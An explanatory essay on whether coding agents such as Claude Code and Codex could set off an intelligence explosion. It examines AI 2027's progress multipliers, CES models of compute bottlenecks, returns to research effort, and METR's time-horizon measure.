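# Coding agents and the intelligence-explosion premise: the evidence of 2025 and 2026

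## The claim that automating AI research leads to an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, the improved systems do that work faster, and the cycle quickly takes machine ability far beyond human ability. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in the mid-1960s. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) opened with his line that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines".

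Recent versions of the argument assume a less capable machine than Good's, one that only needs to be good at AI research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness" that a vast number of copies of such a system could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. The first stage of this narrower argument can be observed, because AI research runs on software and AI now writes software.

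### Coding agents and the rest of AI research

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human input. The programmer describes a task, such as a bug to fix. The agent searches the project's files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Earlier coding assistants mostly suggested a few lines at a time and left the programmer to run and fix the code.

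Two products made such agents widely available in 2025. The AI company Anthropic announced Claude Code as a limited research preview on 24 February, in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025). Anthropic wrote that in early testing it finished in a single pass some tasks that would normally take a person 45 minutes or more. OpenAI released Codex CLI, which runs in the programmer's terminal, on 16 April. It was the company's first significant open-source tool since 2019, according to Kahn (2025) in *OpenAI debuts new ‘reasoning’ models and coding agent*. A month later, OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) presented a larger version that works in the cloud on many tasks in parallel. Each task runs in its own isolated copy of the project and usually takes between one and 30 minutes. Claude Code's annualized revenue had passed $2.5 billion by early February 2026, according to the AI Futures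 Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

OpenAI's engineers at first gave Codex what OpenAI called "repetitive, well-scoped tasks", including renaming, restructuring code and writing tests. This is real work, but it is only part of AI R&D. For example, a researcher may suspect that a change to the training method will make models cheaper to train. She has to decide whether the idea deserves computing time and design a comparison that isolates its effect. Someone then writes the code, and small models train for days. Afterwards, she must judge whether the difference is noise and whether it will survive at a hundred times the scale.

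Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, sort these activities into two groups. Experiment implementation covers coding up, running and monitoring experiments. Experiment selection covers having ideas, ranking them and interpreting results, which requires a skill called research taste. In their sketch of a typical month at an AI company, most of the computing power goes into one big training run. Several teams share the rest, each training one small model a week and debugging on even smaller ones in between. They expect implementation to be automated first, because there is plenty of code to train on and a computer can often check whether code works.

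### How *AI 2027* gets from coding agents to superintelligence

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) turned the argument into a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which builds its models chiefly to speed up its own research. In mid-2025 its agents are impressive but unreliable. By early 2026 a model named Agent-1 helps OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace. It is almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering, but its research taste only matches that of a 25th-percentile scientist at the company.

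In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-3 fully automates coding in March 2027. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times human speed. This raises the pace of algorithmic progress only fourfold, because additional coding labour brings diminishing returns and other parts of research hold it up. OpenBrain therefore has the copies build training environments that teach research taste and large-scale teamwork, the skills they still lack. Progress reaches ten times the normal pace in June, when removing the remaining human researchers would still slow the work by half, and 25 times in August. In September, Agent-4, a better AI researcher than any human, raises it to about 50 times. Superintelligence follows in December.

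The scenario calls these figures the AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that one week with AI yields as much progress as 1.5 weeks without it, including the time spent waiting for experiments. The multiplier compares speeds rather than eventual totals, so with a multiplier of 100, research that would have reached a limit after ten years reaches the same limit after about five weeks. It also counts only progress from better algorithms. *AI 2027* estimates that these supply about half of AI progress, while growth in computing power supplies the other half and continues at its ordinary rate. A tenfold multiplier therefore speeds up overall progress by a factor of (10 + 1)/2, or 5.5, which *AI 2027* gives as about 5.

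The scenario's technical supplement, the *Takeoff Forecast*, assigns a multiplier to each of four milestones. The last column of the table below gives the median estimate of how long human researchers would need to reach the next milestone without AI help or more hardware.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the scenario | Progress multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
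| Superhuman coder | The coding in AI research, as well as the best human coder, faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | 5 | 4 (with a 15% chance of 0) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for the whole job of an AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 | 250 | 95 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | December 2027 | 2,000 | – |

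The medians in the last column add up to well over a century of human work. The multipliers reduce that to nine months, so the whole forecast depends on them. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% confidence interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

The title of *AI 2027* gives the authors' single most likely year, but their median estimates were later. *Introducing AI 2027*, on co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. A critic in the forum discussion *Comments on AI 2027* found the branding "very odd" for that reason. The group has since moved its dates more than once, but its reasoning has stayed much the same.

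### Three different speedups

That chain runs through three quantities that news about coding agents tends to blur together: uplift in coding, uplift in research labour, and faster overall progress. Suppose a job takes ten weeks, five of coding followed by five of other work, and an agent makes the coding instant. The job now takes five weeks. Coding has become infinitely fast and the job goes twice as fast, which is the most that any coding tool could achieve here. In general, if coding takes up a share *f* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

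1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times faster. With *f* at one half, a hundredfold uplift in coding gives 1.98. With *f* at one fifth, even instant code gives only 1.25. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.

Now suppose the ten weeks are a researcher's own working time, so that research labour has doubled. The company still has the same chips, and twice as many experiments are waiting to run on them. If, for illustration, algorithms then improve 1.5 times as fast and account for half of all progress, overall progress is 1.25 times as fast as before. The same tool has given an infinite uplift in coding, a doubling of research labour and a 25% gain in the speed of progress, and a company could truthfully advertise any of the three.

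Kokotajlo and Lifland object to one use of Amdahl's law. They argue that its limit on speedup holds only while people keep doing the same steps in the same proportions. An AI that codes no faster than a human but chooses experiments extremely well can more than double the rate of progress, even if coding still takes half of the researchers' time, because they learn more from each experiment. This is right, but it is a point about research taste. A tool that only speeds up coding can exceed the limit only if researchers reorganise their work to take advantage of code that is quick to write. Kokotajlo and Lifland try to estimate how much this would help.

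Their superhuman coder, by definition, lets a company spend 5% of its computing power on 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than its top coder. They estimate that this makes the coding part of research about 100 times faster. They expect the largest gain to come from using the chips flexibly. A team that normally has a fifth of the company's computing power would go perhaps 1.5 times faster if it got all of it, since the chips would idle while people wrote code. With instant code it could go about five times faster, and the company could always give the chips to its best project. They estimate that this flexibility speeds up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Smaller experiments contribute another factor of 1.2 to 2. Reducing waste contributes the same, as agents catch bugs before a run starts and stop failed runs early. More elaborate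 experiments contribute a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. They lower the estimate somewhat because identical copies share blind spots. The combined speedup is 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10, and they settle on 5.

The best-known advocates of the explosion estimate that a hundredfold uplift in coding would produce a fivefold gain in algorithmic progress, and a smaller one overall. Even the fivefold figure is uncertain. When they extended the same method to the superhuman AI researcher, it gave a multiplier of 417, which they judged too high and list among the method's limitations. The 25 in the table comes from two other estimates. One begins with human researchers working 30 times faster on an unchanged stock of chips, which they guess would multiply progress by 7. It then adjusts for more workers, better workers and lost diversity, and ends at 26. The other starts from interviews with five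 current or former employees of leading AI companies and ends at 24.

Beyond that point, the argument depends on research taste. In a small survey of eight of the authors' acquaintances at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the median answers implied that a company staffed entirely by its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed by its median researchers, with a factor of 3.25 due to taste alone. The superintelligent researcher is defined as two such jumps above the best human. Squaring 3.25 gives roughly 10, which accounts for the step from 25 to 250. Nobody has observed research taste above the human range, so this is an extrapolation from eight people's impressions of their colleagues. The authors acknowledge that they rely heavily on intuition, and the exercise is useful because a reader can see how each guess affects the result.

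The group's later model, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), makes the dependence on taste explicit. Its first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a project's entire coding staff, so that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI if it had to rely on one or the other. The explosion proper can begin only after this stage. In some simulations the model reaches superintelligence within months, and in others progress stalls until more computing power is available. Further gains in coding matter less and less along the way, because the supply of chips limits how many experiments can be run.

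### Four steps, and what would test them

The premise therefore has four steps: agents automate coding, which speeds up research labour, which speeds up AI progress, and the gains feed back so that progress keeps accelerating. Each of the first three could hold while the next fails. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reported that researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, and the University of Oxford have proposed 14 metrics for tracking how far companies automate AI R&D and how well they oversee it. For this argument, it is enough to ask what each step predicts.

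If agents are automating coding, they should complete the engineering tasks that AI companies have, including ones that take a skilled person days, and people should be able to use the results with little repair. High scores on tidy test problems would be weaker evidence. The claim that agents are automating coding would look weak if they produced a great deal of code but engineers spent the hours saved reviewing, fixing or discarding it. The share of code that AI writes doesn't settle the question, because it could be high in either case.

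Agents would be increasing research labour if the same people finished more research of the same quality, trying more ideas and designing, running and understanding more experiments per month. The cleanest evidence would be a trial that gives agents to some researchers and withholds them from others. If code output multiplied but the number of completed studies barely changed, then either coding was not what limited research or the work has shifted to managing agents.

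In the third step, AI models should improve faster than their earlier trend, and faster than growth in computing power and staff can explain. A faster trend alone is ambiguous, because companies have also been buying far more chips. It would be evidence against this step if research labour clearly increased but algorithms improved no faster than before, while experiments that were ready to run waited for hardware.

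Feedback, the fourth step, is the hardest to observe, and it separates an explosion from a useful tool. If a company's agents double its pace once and the pace then holds steady, that confirms the first three steps but does not support the fourth. The software version of the claim requires each doubling of AI ability to take less time than the last on a fixed stock of hardware. Better AI means more and better research effort, but each further improvement takes more effort than the one before because researchers find the easy ideas first. If doublings kept getting shorter after AI had taken over a large part of research, that would favour the explosion, while a burst followed by a return to the old rate would count heavily against it.

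### Where sceptics expect the limit

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this picture at a more basic level. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" technologies even though both transformed society. They oppose treating AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. In a later restatement, *AI as Normal Technology*, they stress the long causal chain between a more capable model and any effect on society. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that this would remain true even if AI systems learned to improve themselves. Someone could therefore accept all four steps and still agree with them about AI's effects outside the laboratory.

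Narayanan has a further argument that does bear on the speed of AI development. As Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, put it to him in their *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, systems such as self-driving cars have to fail in real conditions in order to learn. Developers must wait for that experience to accumulate, and the public may not volunteer to be test subjects. Waymo's self-driving cars have been in development for some 20 years. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this need for real-world experience with *AI 2027*, where superintelligence is developed in relative isolation inside one company. On Narayanan and Kapoor's account, invention leads to products, then to adoption, then to changes in how organisations work, and the early stages can advance only with feedback from the later ones.

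This limit applies less to AI research than to self-driving cars, because an AI company can try out a new training method on its own chips without asking the public to do anything. The objection is stronger against general superintelligence, which has to be good at tasks whose results appear only in the outside world. It also has some force against automated research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that it looks very hard to get reliable answers for training an AI's research judgment. They give a 30% chance that getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher requires solving a scientific problem that would take humans alone about two to 15 years.

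Other sceptics think the limit lies within AI research itself. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who modelled AI progress at the research institute Epoch AI, expect that a large number of automated researchers would soon run short of compute, experiments and data, which would then limit progress. Erdil and Matthew Barnett make a related case, which Kokotajlo and Lifland answer point by point. Erdil and Barnett note that, by the usual economic estimates, R&D explains only about 20% of growth in labour productivity, and most of the rest comes from more capital per hour worked. They expect AI's value likewise to come from wide use across the economy. They also think the need for experiments and data would probably stop a software explosion before it made algorithms even ten times more efficient. Finally, they argue that AI research requires such a broad set of abilities that machines may master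 it only after most other work.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply to the last point that companies have every incentive to automate their own research first, that the data for it is readily available to them, and that coding has already proved unusually easy to automate. The success of Claude Code and Codex supports the claim about coding but provides little evidence about research taste, where the reply most needs support. The two camps are closer on compute than their conclusions suggest. Even in *AI 2027*, 300,000 superhuman researchers, each thinking about 50 times faster than a human, produce only a fiftyfold gain in algorithmic progress because they lack chips for experiments. Erdil and Besiroglu would expect the shortage to limit progress much earlier, and the disagreement is over how far better-chosen experiments can make up for a fixed supply of computing power.

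## Economic models of how compute and experiments limit AI research

Economists use a standard formula to estimate how far one input can make up for a shortage of another. If a factory owner hires more workers but buys no more machines, output rises by an amount that depends on how well workers can replace machines. Most economic work on the intelligence explosion applies this formula to an AI company, with research labour in place of the workers and experiment compute in place of the machines.

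### More labour on the same chips

The formula is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES function:

F = (αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is experiment compute, the computing power a company uses to test research ideas. L is research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it. F is the research output that K and L produce together, which many writers treat as the pace of software progress. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour.

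The exponent ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When ρ is positive, enough labour can produce any amount of research, however few chips there are. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, K^α × L^(1−α), in which extra labour always helps, but by less and less. When ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and a fixed stock of chips puts a ceiling on output. As labour grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and output approaches its maximum of α^(1/ρ) × K. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ. The Cobb-Douglas case is σ = 1, and any value below 1 implies a ceiling.

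The table sets α at 0.5, keeps compute fixed and starts from an output of 1.

| ρ | σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

With ten times the labour, setting ρ to 0 or −0.2 gives similar results. With a thousand times the labour, the results differ by a factor of three, and beyond that the gap keeps growing because only ρ = −0.2 imposes a ceiling. The ceiling depends heavily on α, which most published examples set at one half for convenience. If compute has two thirds of the weight instead, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 drops from 32 to about 8.

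These numbers allow a quick check of the progress multipliers in *AI 2027*. With α at one half, the scenario's fivefold pace for a superhuman coder is possible only if ρ is above about −0.43. The 25-fold pace for a superhuman AI researcher needs a ρ above −0.22, and the 2,000-fold pace for superintelligence needs one above −0.09, which is very nearly Cobb-Douglas. Kokotajlo and Lifland did not use this formula, and better research taste could get around the limit, because a researcher who learns twice as much from each experiment has in effect doubled K. The evaluation nonprofit METR estimated a doubling of the pace for Anthropic in November 2026, but nearly every ceiling in the table allows that, so the estimate does little to narrow down ρ.

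### Returns to research effort

A high ceiling isn't enough for an explosion. Research effort also has to grow fast enough to outrun the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a review whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, write the race between the two forces as

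dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the quality of the software, E is effective research labour, λ measures how much extra labour speeds things up and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in step with A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises over time if the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, is greater than 1. Below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and the feedback fizzles out.

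Chan and colleagues work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages from historical data on three fields of AI. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster than today after about a year and a half. But a λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2.6, although researchers working in parallel normally duplicate some of each other's work. The ratio r may still be informative when the values of λ and β look wrong, but it is an unreliable basis for extrapolation.

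Published estimates of r fall on both sides of the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central values of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21). Chan and colleagues point to errors in both directions. The estimates mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r. But the estimates also come from years when companies were rapidly buying more chips, so they may overstate r by crediting researchers with gains that the extra chips made possible.

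The analysis above does not account for a shortage of experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put the CES function inside the equation for progress and derive a condition for an explosion that depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r > 1 is still enough. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of the formula feeds back, and the condition tightens to r × (1 − α) > 1. With α at one half, r has to exceed 2, and none of the central estimates above is that high. If σ is below 1, there is no explosion unless ideas get easier to find as the field advances, in which case human researchers could set one off without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible.

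### When people still do part of the work

These conditions assume that AI has already taken over all research labour. Tadepalli's model relaxes this assumption and separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. In the model, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks and the automated workforce doesn't grow.

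For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of AI's efficiency at fixed tasks (0.92 a year in logarithmic terms, or about 2.5-fold) by the growth rate of laboratory staff (0.86), which gives a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold. The return for capability, based on growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, is 3.45, well above it. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges, 49% of 200,000 simulations produced an explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading that as a probability, and uncertainty about efficiency alone accounts for 45% of the variation. The model counts only the chips that run AI researchers as compute and leaves out the chips those researchers need for experiments, so it does not address the bottleneck that sceptics stress most.

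In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask more directly how much more research a company gets done when its model improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. In Epoch's data, multiplying effective compute by *e* (about 2.7) adds about 6.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must multiply research effort by at least *e*, or about 15% per point.

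The observed figure is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. If the fourfold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey is accurate, and there was no speedup at the start, each point corresponds to a speedup of about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also describes people's own productivity, and labour is only one part of research effort. However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gains probably came late, so the latest points may have added more. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger.

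### Two opposite estimates from the same four laboratories

The results above all depend on σ, which only one study has tried to measure in AI research. Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. The more easily a company can substitute compute for researchers, the more compute per employee it should buy in response. If companies minimise costs, the size of that response is σ.

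In the first version, the input alongside labour is simply research compute. Each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute was associated with about 2.6% more compute per employee, an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). By this estimate, compute and labour are strong substitutes, so an intelligence explosion remains possible.

The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models, and counts these by dividing research compute by training compute. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and large experiments are needed in fixed proportions, so extra researchers add nothing without extra large experiments.

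The same purchases support opposite conclusions about whether compute can replace labour, depending on whether its price is measured per unit of computation or per near-frontier experiment. A unit of computation got cheaper, and companies bought much more of it, as expected if compute can replace labour. But the largest models grew so fast that the cost of a single near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments, as expected if research can't be done without them.

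I would be a mistake to treat the two numbers as equally well measured, or either as well measured.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute went to research, so Whitfill and Wu took a ratio from one press report, which put OpenAI's research spending in 2024 at a third of its training spending, and applied it to every company and year. This especially weakens the second estimate. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments can't change. Because the regression also controls for training compute, only headcount is left to vary. The −0.10 therefore reflects how staff numbers moved with relative prices, and it can't show whether companies ever substituted staff for large experiments.

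The first estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, but only the lower value implies a ceiling. Both later joined Cunningham's team, which calls the findings inconclusive.

### What laboratories use their compute for

Later estimates of the split are far from one to three. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million, or 10%, went to the final training runs for GPT-4.5 and other released models. The rest went to experiments, basic research, synthetic data production and other development work. Epoch AI calculated the split by subtracting its own estimates of the released models' training costs from OpenAI's reported total compute expenses. It counted only the run that produced each released version and excluded preparatory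 trial runs. That definition may explain part of the gap with the press report. Epoch AI has since found the same pattern at other laboratories.

The 90% is an upper bound on experiment compute because it includes synthetic data production. Even so, it shows that experiments are a major expense. A company that pays this much for them evidently doesn't believe that talented researchers with little compute would do as well, though it may also be spending the money this way because chips are the one input it can expand quickly.

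Coding agents are now changing how research compute is divided. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, though they found no public figure for the share itself. Compute used to run agents is unavailable for the experiments those agents design. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that experiments will still need more compute than the AI researchers themselves, with the leading company eventually using 35% of its compute for research experiments, 20% for synthetic data and only 5 to 10% for running its AI researchers.

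AI companies also increase their compute over time. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's R&D compute spending would grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. When compute (K) is rising too, progress can speed up even if σ is low, so a faster pace alone is weak evidence of how well labour can replace compute.

### Whether the bottleneck comes early or late

With so little direct evidence, both camps argue partly from analogy. Researchers at Epoch AI argued for an early bottleneck by comparing AI research to the rest of the economy, where labour and capital usually complement each other. One well-known estimate for American manufacturing puts σ at 0.7, or a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research is similar, they said, a software-only explosion would stall before efficiency improved tenfold. With ρ at −0.4, the CES formula limits research to about six times its present pace. As a company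 approaches that limit, research effort stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows again.

In his reply, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson accepts that there may be a ceiling but expects it to matter only late in the process. He notes that economists estimate ρ from situations in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also capture the effect of adding workers, but AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. The estimates mostly cover short periods, and over decades economies behave more like the Cobb-Douglas case, perhaps because firms invent ways of working that suit the resources they have most of. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise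 their work in days or weeks.

Davidson also argues that if a ceiling of six were right, trillions of superintelligent researchers could not make software improve even ten times faster than it does today. He finds that implausible, given how much such researchers could do with smaller experiments, better designs and early stopping, and so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This argument rests on an intuition about the quantity in dispute, and he concedes that a sceptic could simply accept the low ceiling.

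His best argument is that researchers need chips only to run experiments. If better software halves the computing power an experiment needs, a company can run twice as many on the same chips. Both inputs then grow together. In the CES formula, doubling both K and L doubles F whatever the value of ρ, so the ceiling rises with every improvement and the condition for an explosion goes back to r > 1.

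Sceptics answer that useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest models. When software gets more efficient, the company also makes its best model more ambitious, so the number of near-frontier experiments it can run stays the same. Forethought responds that this argument doesn't fit the past decade, when algorithms kept improving even as the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell. The number fell because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. I think this exchange accounts for most of the disagreement about ρ.

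 What matters in it is how small an experiment can be and still predict what will work at full scale.

The two sides' forecasts differ less than their arguments do. Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who leans towards the view that bottlenecks are strong, puts the chance of software progress on that scale at about 15%.

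### Gains that depend on scale or on data

In the February 2026 review, Ho also answers Davidson's point about the past decade. Software progress looks extraordinarily fast. Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two models are not that different in design.

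One explanation is that some algorithms help only at large scale. Epoch AI describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 training calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continued to 10^23, roughly the scale of recent large models in their data, the combined gain from the transformer and later refinements would be more than 20,000-fold. Nearly all of that gain would come from the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and training data.

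If this is right, much of the apparent progress from new discoveries came from a few old ones that became more valuable as training runs grew. Algorithms could then keep improving even as near-frontier experiments became scarcer, because companies were applying earlier ideas with more compute. Historical estimates of r would also be too high, because they attribute gains from scale to researchers, and those gains would stop if compute stopped growing.

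The evidence is thin, however. Gundlach's team ran no experiment larger than 10^18 calculations, so the 20,000-fold figure extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. Their results also partly support the other side, because the transformer was already ahead in the smallest comparison. A small experiment would have identified the better architecture, though it would have greatly understated the advantage. The other side's case is weaker for ideas whose ranking changes with scale. Ho cites Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Chan and colleagues leave the question open, noting that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models and might get better at it.

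Better data is the other explanation. Companies have moved from raw web text to filtered and synthetic material, and they spend billions on data and training environments. The effect can be large in distillation, where a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of BERT's training compute. But someone has to train the larger model first, so distillation reduces the compute needed for existing abilities without adding new ones.

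Whether data gains strengthen or weaken the case for an explosion depends on whether AI systems can produce the data. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering web text is probably a one-time boost, while AI systems might help build the environments in which later models practise. That could weaken the compute bottleneck, and Ho raises the possibility of an explosion driven by better training environments alone. Such an explosion is most plausible in coding, mathematics and AI research itself, where a computer can check the answers. Chan and colleagues note that progress in biology may have to wait for slower and more expensive feedback from the real world.

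### Dividing research among many agents

Adding AI researchers speeds up progress only if there is enough useful work for them to do in parallel. The usual equation for progress allows for some duplicated work, through a λ below 1, but still implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026) objects in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and start again.

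AI research also has such sequences. Each step of a training run depends on earlier steps, so more chips allow more runs side by side but don't shorten any one of them. The longest runs now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Researchers also have to share results and avoid repeating each other's work. Copies of one model can easily share code and notes, but they have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

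He therefore adds a further input, parallelization technology, which covers whatever helps a large group divide work and recombine it. Tools that let teams of agents coordinate are one example. The scarcer of this technology and raw research effort sets the pace, which leaves three possibilities:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual condition on r still decides the outcome.
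- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than AI technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but later.
- If it only keeps up with ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

On this account, an r above 1 no longer guarantees an explosion, though an r below 1 still rules one out. Nobody has good estimates of how fast parallelization technology improves. Trammell expects a large one-time gain when machines replace people, because new copies need no training or introduction to the project. This gain would look from outside like the start of an explosion, even if the ceiling then rose only slowly.

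### Experiments that could measure the bottleneck

The most direct test would be for an AI company to give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues propose this, but acknowledge that it would be expensive and suggest using AI labour in place of human labour to reduce the cost. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

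The survey would help to estimate α but would provide very little information about ρ. In the CES formula with equal weights, doubling labour alone raises output by 41% if ρ is 0, by 40% if it is −0.2 and by 33% if it is −1. No manager could judge the difference between the first two, although adding labour can raise output without limit if ρ is 0 but only to 32 times its starting level if ρ is −0.2. A useful experiment has to change the ratio of labour to compute at least tenfold, and preferably a hundredfold. No company could do that by hiring, but it can do it by giving some teams many more agents and the same number of chips for experiments.

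Other proposals address the disputes about scale and coordination. Epoch AI suggests testing individual innovations at larger scales and tracking software progress when researchers are short of compute. Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how far they get in a fixed time. This would show when extra agents start mostly repeating each other's work, and whether better coordination tools change that point. NanoGPT is small enough for outsiders to run the test, but only the companies that train the largest models have the chips to check whether the results hold at that scale.

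## AI 2027's dated predictions and the benchmark record

Outsiders can test the first step of the premise, that agents automate coding, more easily than the later steps, because they can give an agent a programming task and check the result. *AI 2027* also made dated predictions about this step. It predicted a score on a standard coding benchmark, and its supporting forecasts estimated how long a task agents would be able to complete by a given month.

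### How METR measures a time horizon

Most benchmarks report the percentage of problems a model solves, which is hard to relate to a day's work. METR instead reports a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a human expert needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One task of about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, using rules the programmer must infer from examples. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster on graphics chips. A computer scores all the answers.

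METR timed skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or a researcher's estimate if there were none. Each model then tries each task about eight times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, p is the model's chance of success, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which was four to six times shorter than h for the models in the original paper. A model whose 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon has a β of about 0.86. It should solve 36% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon and 12% of tasks ten times as long.

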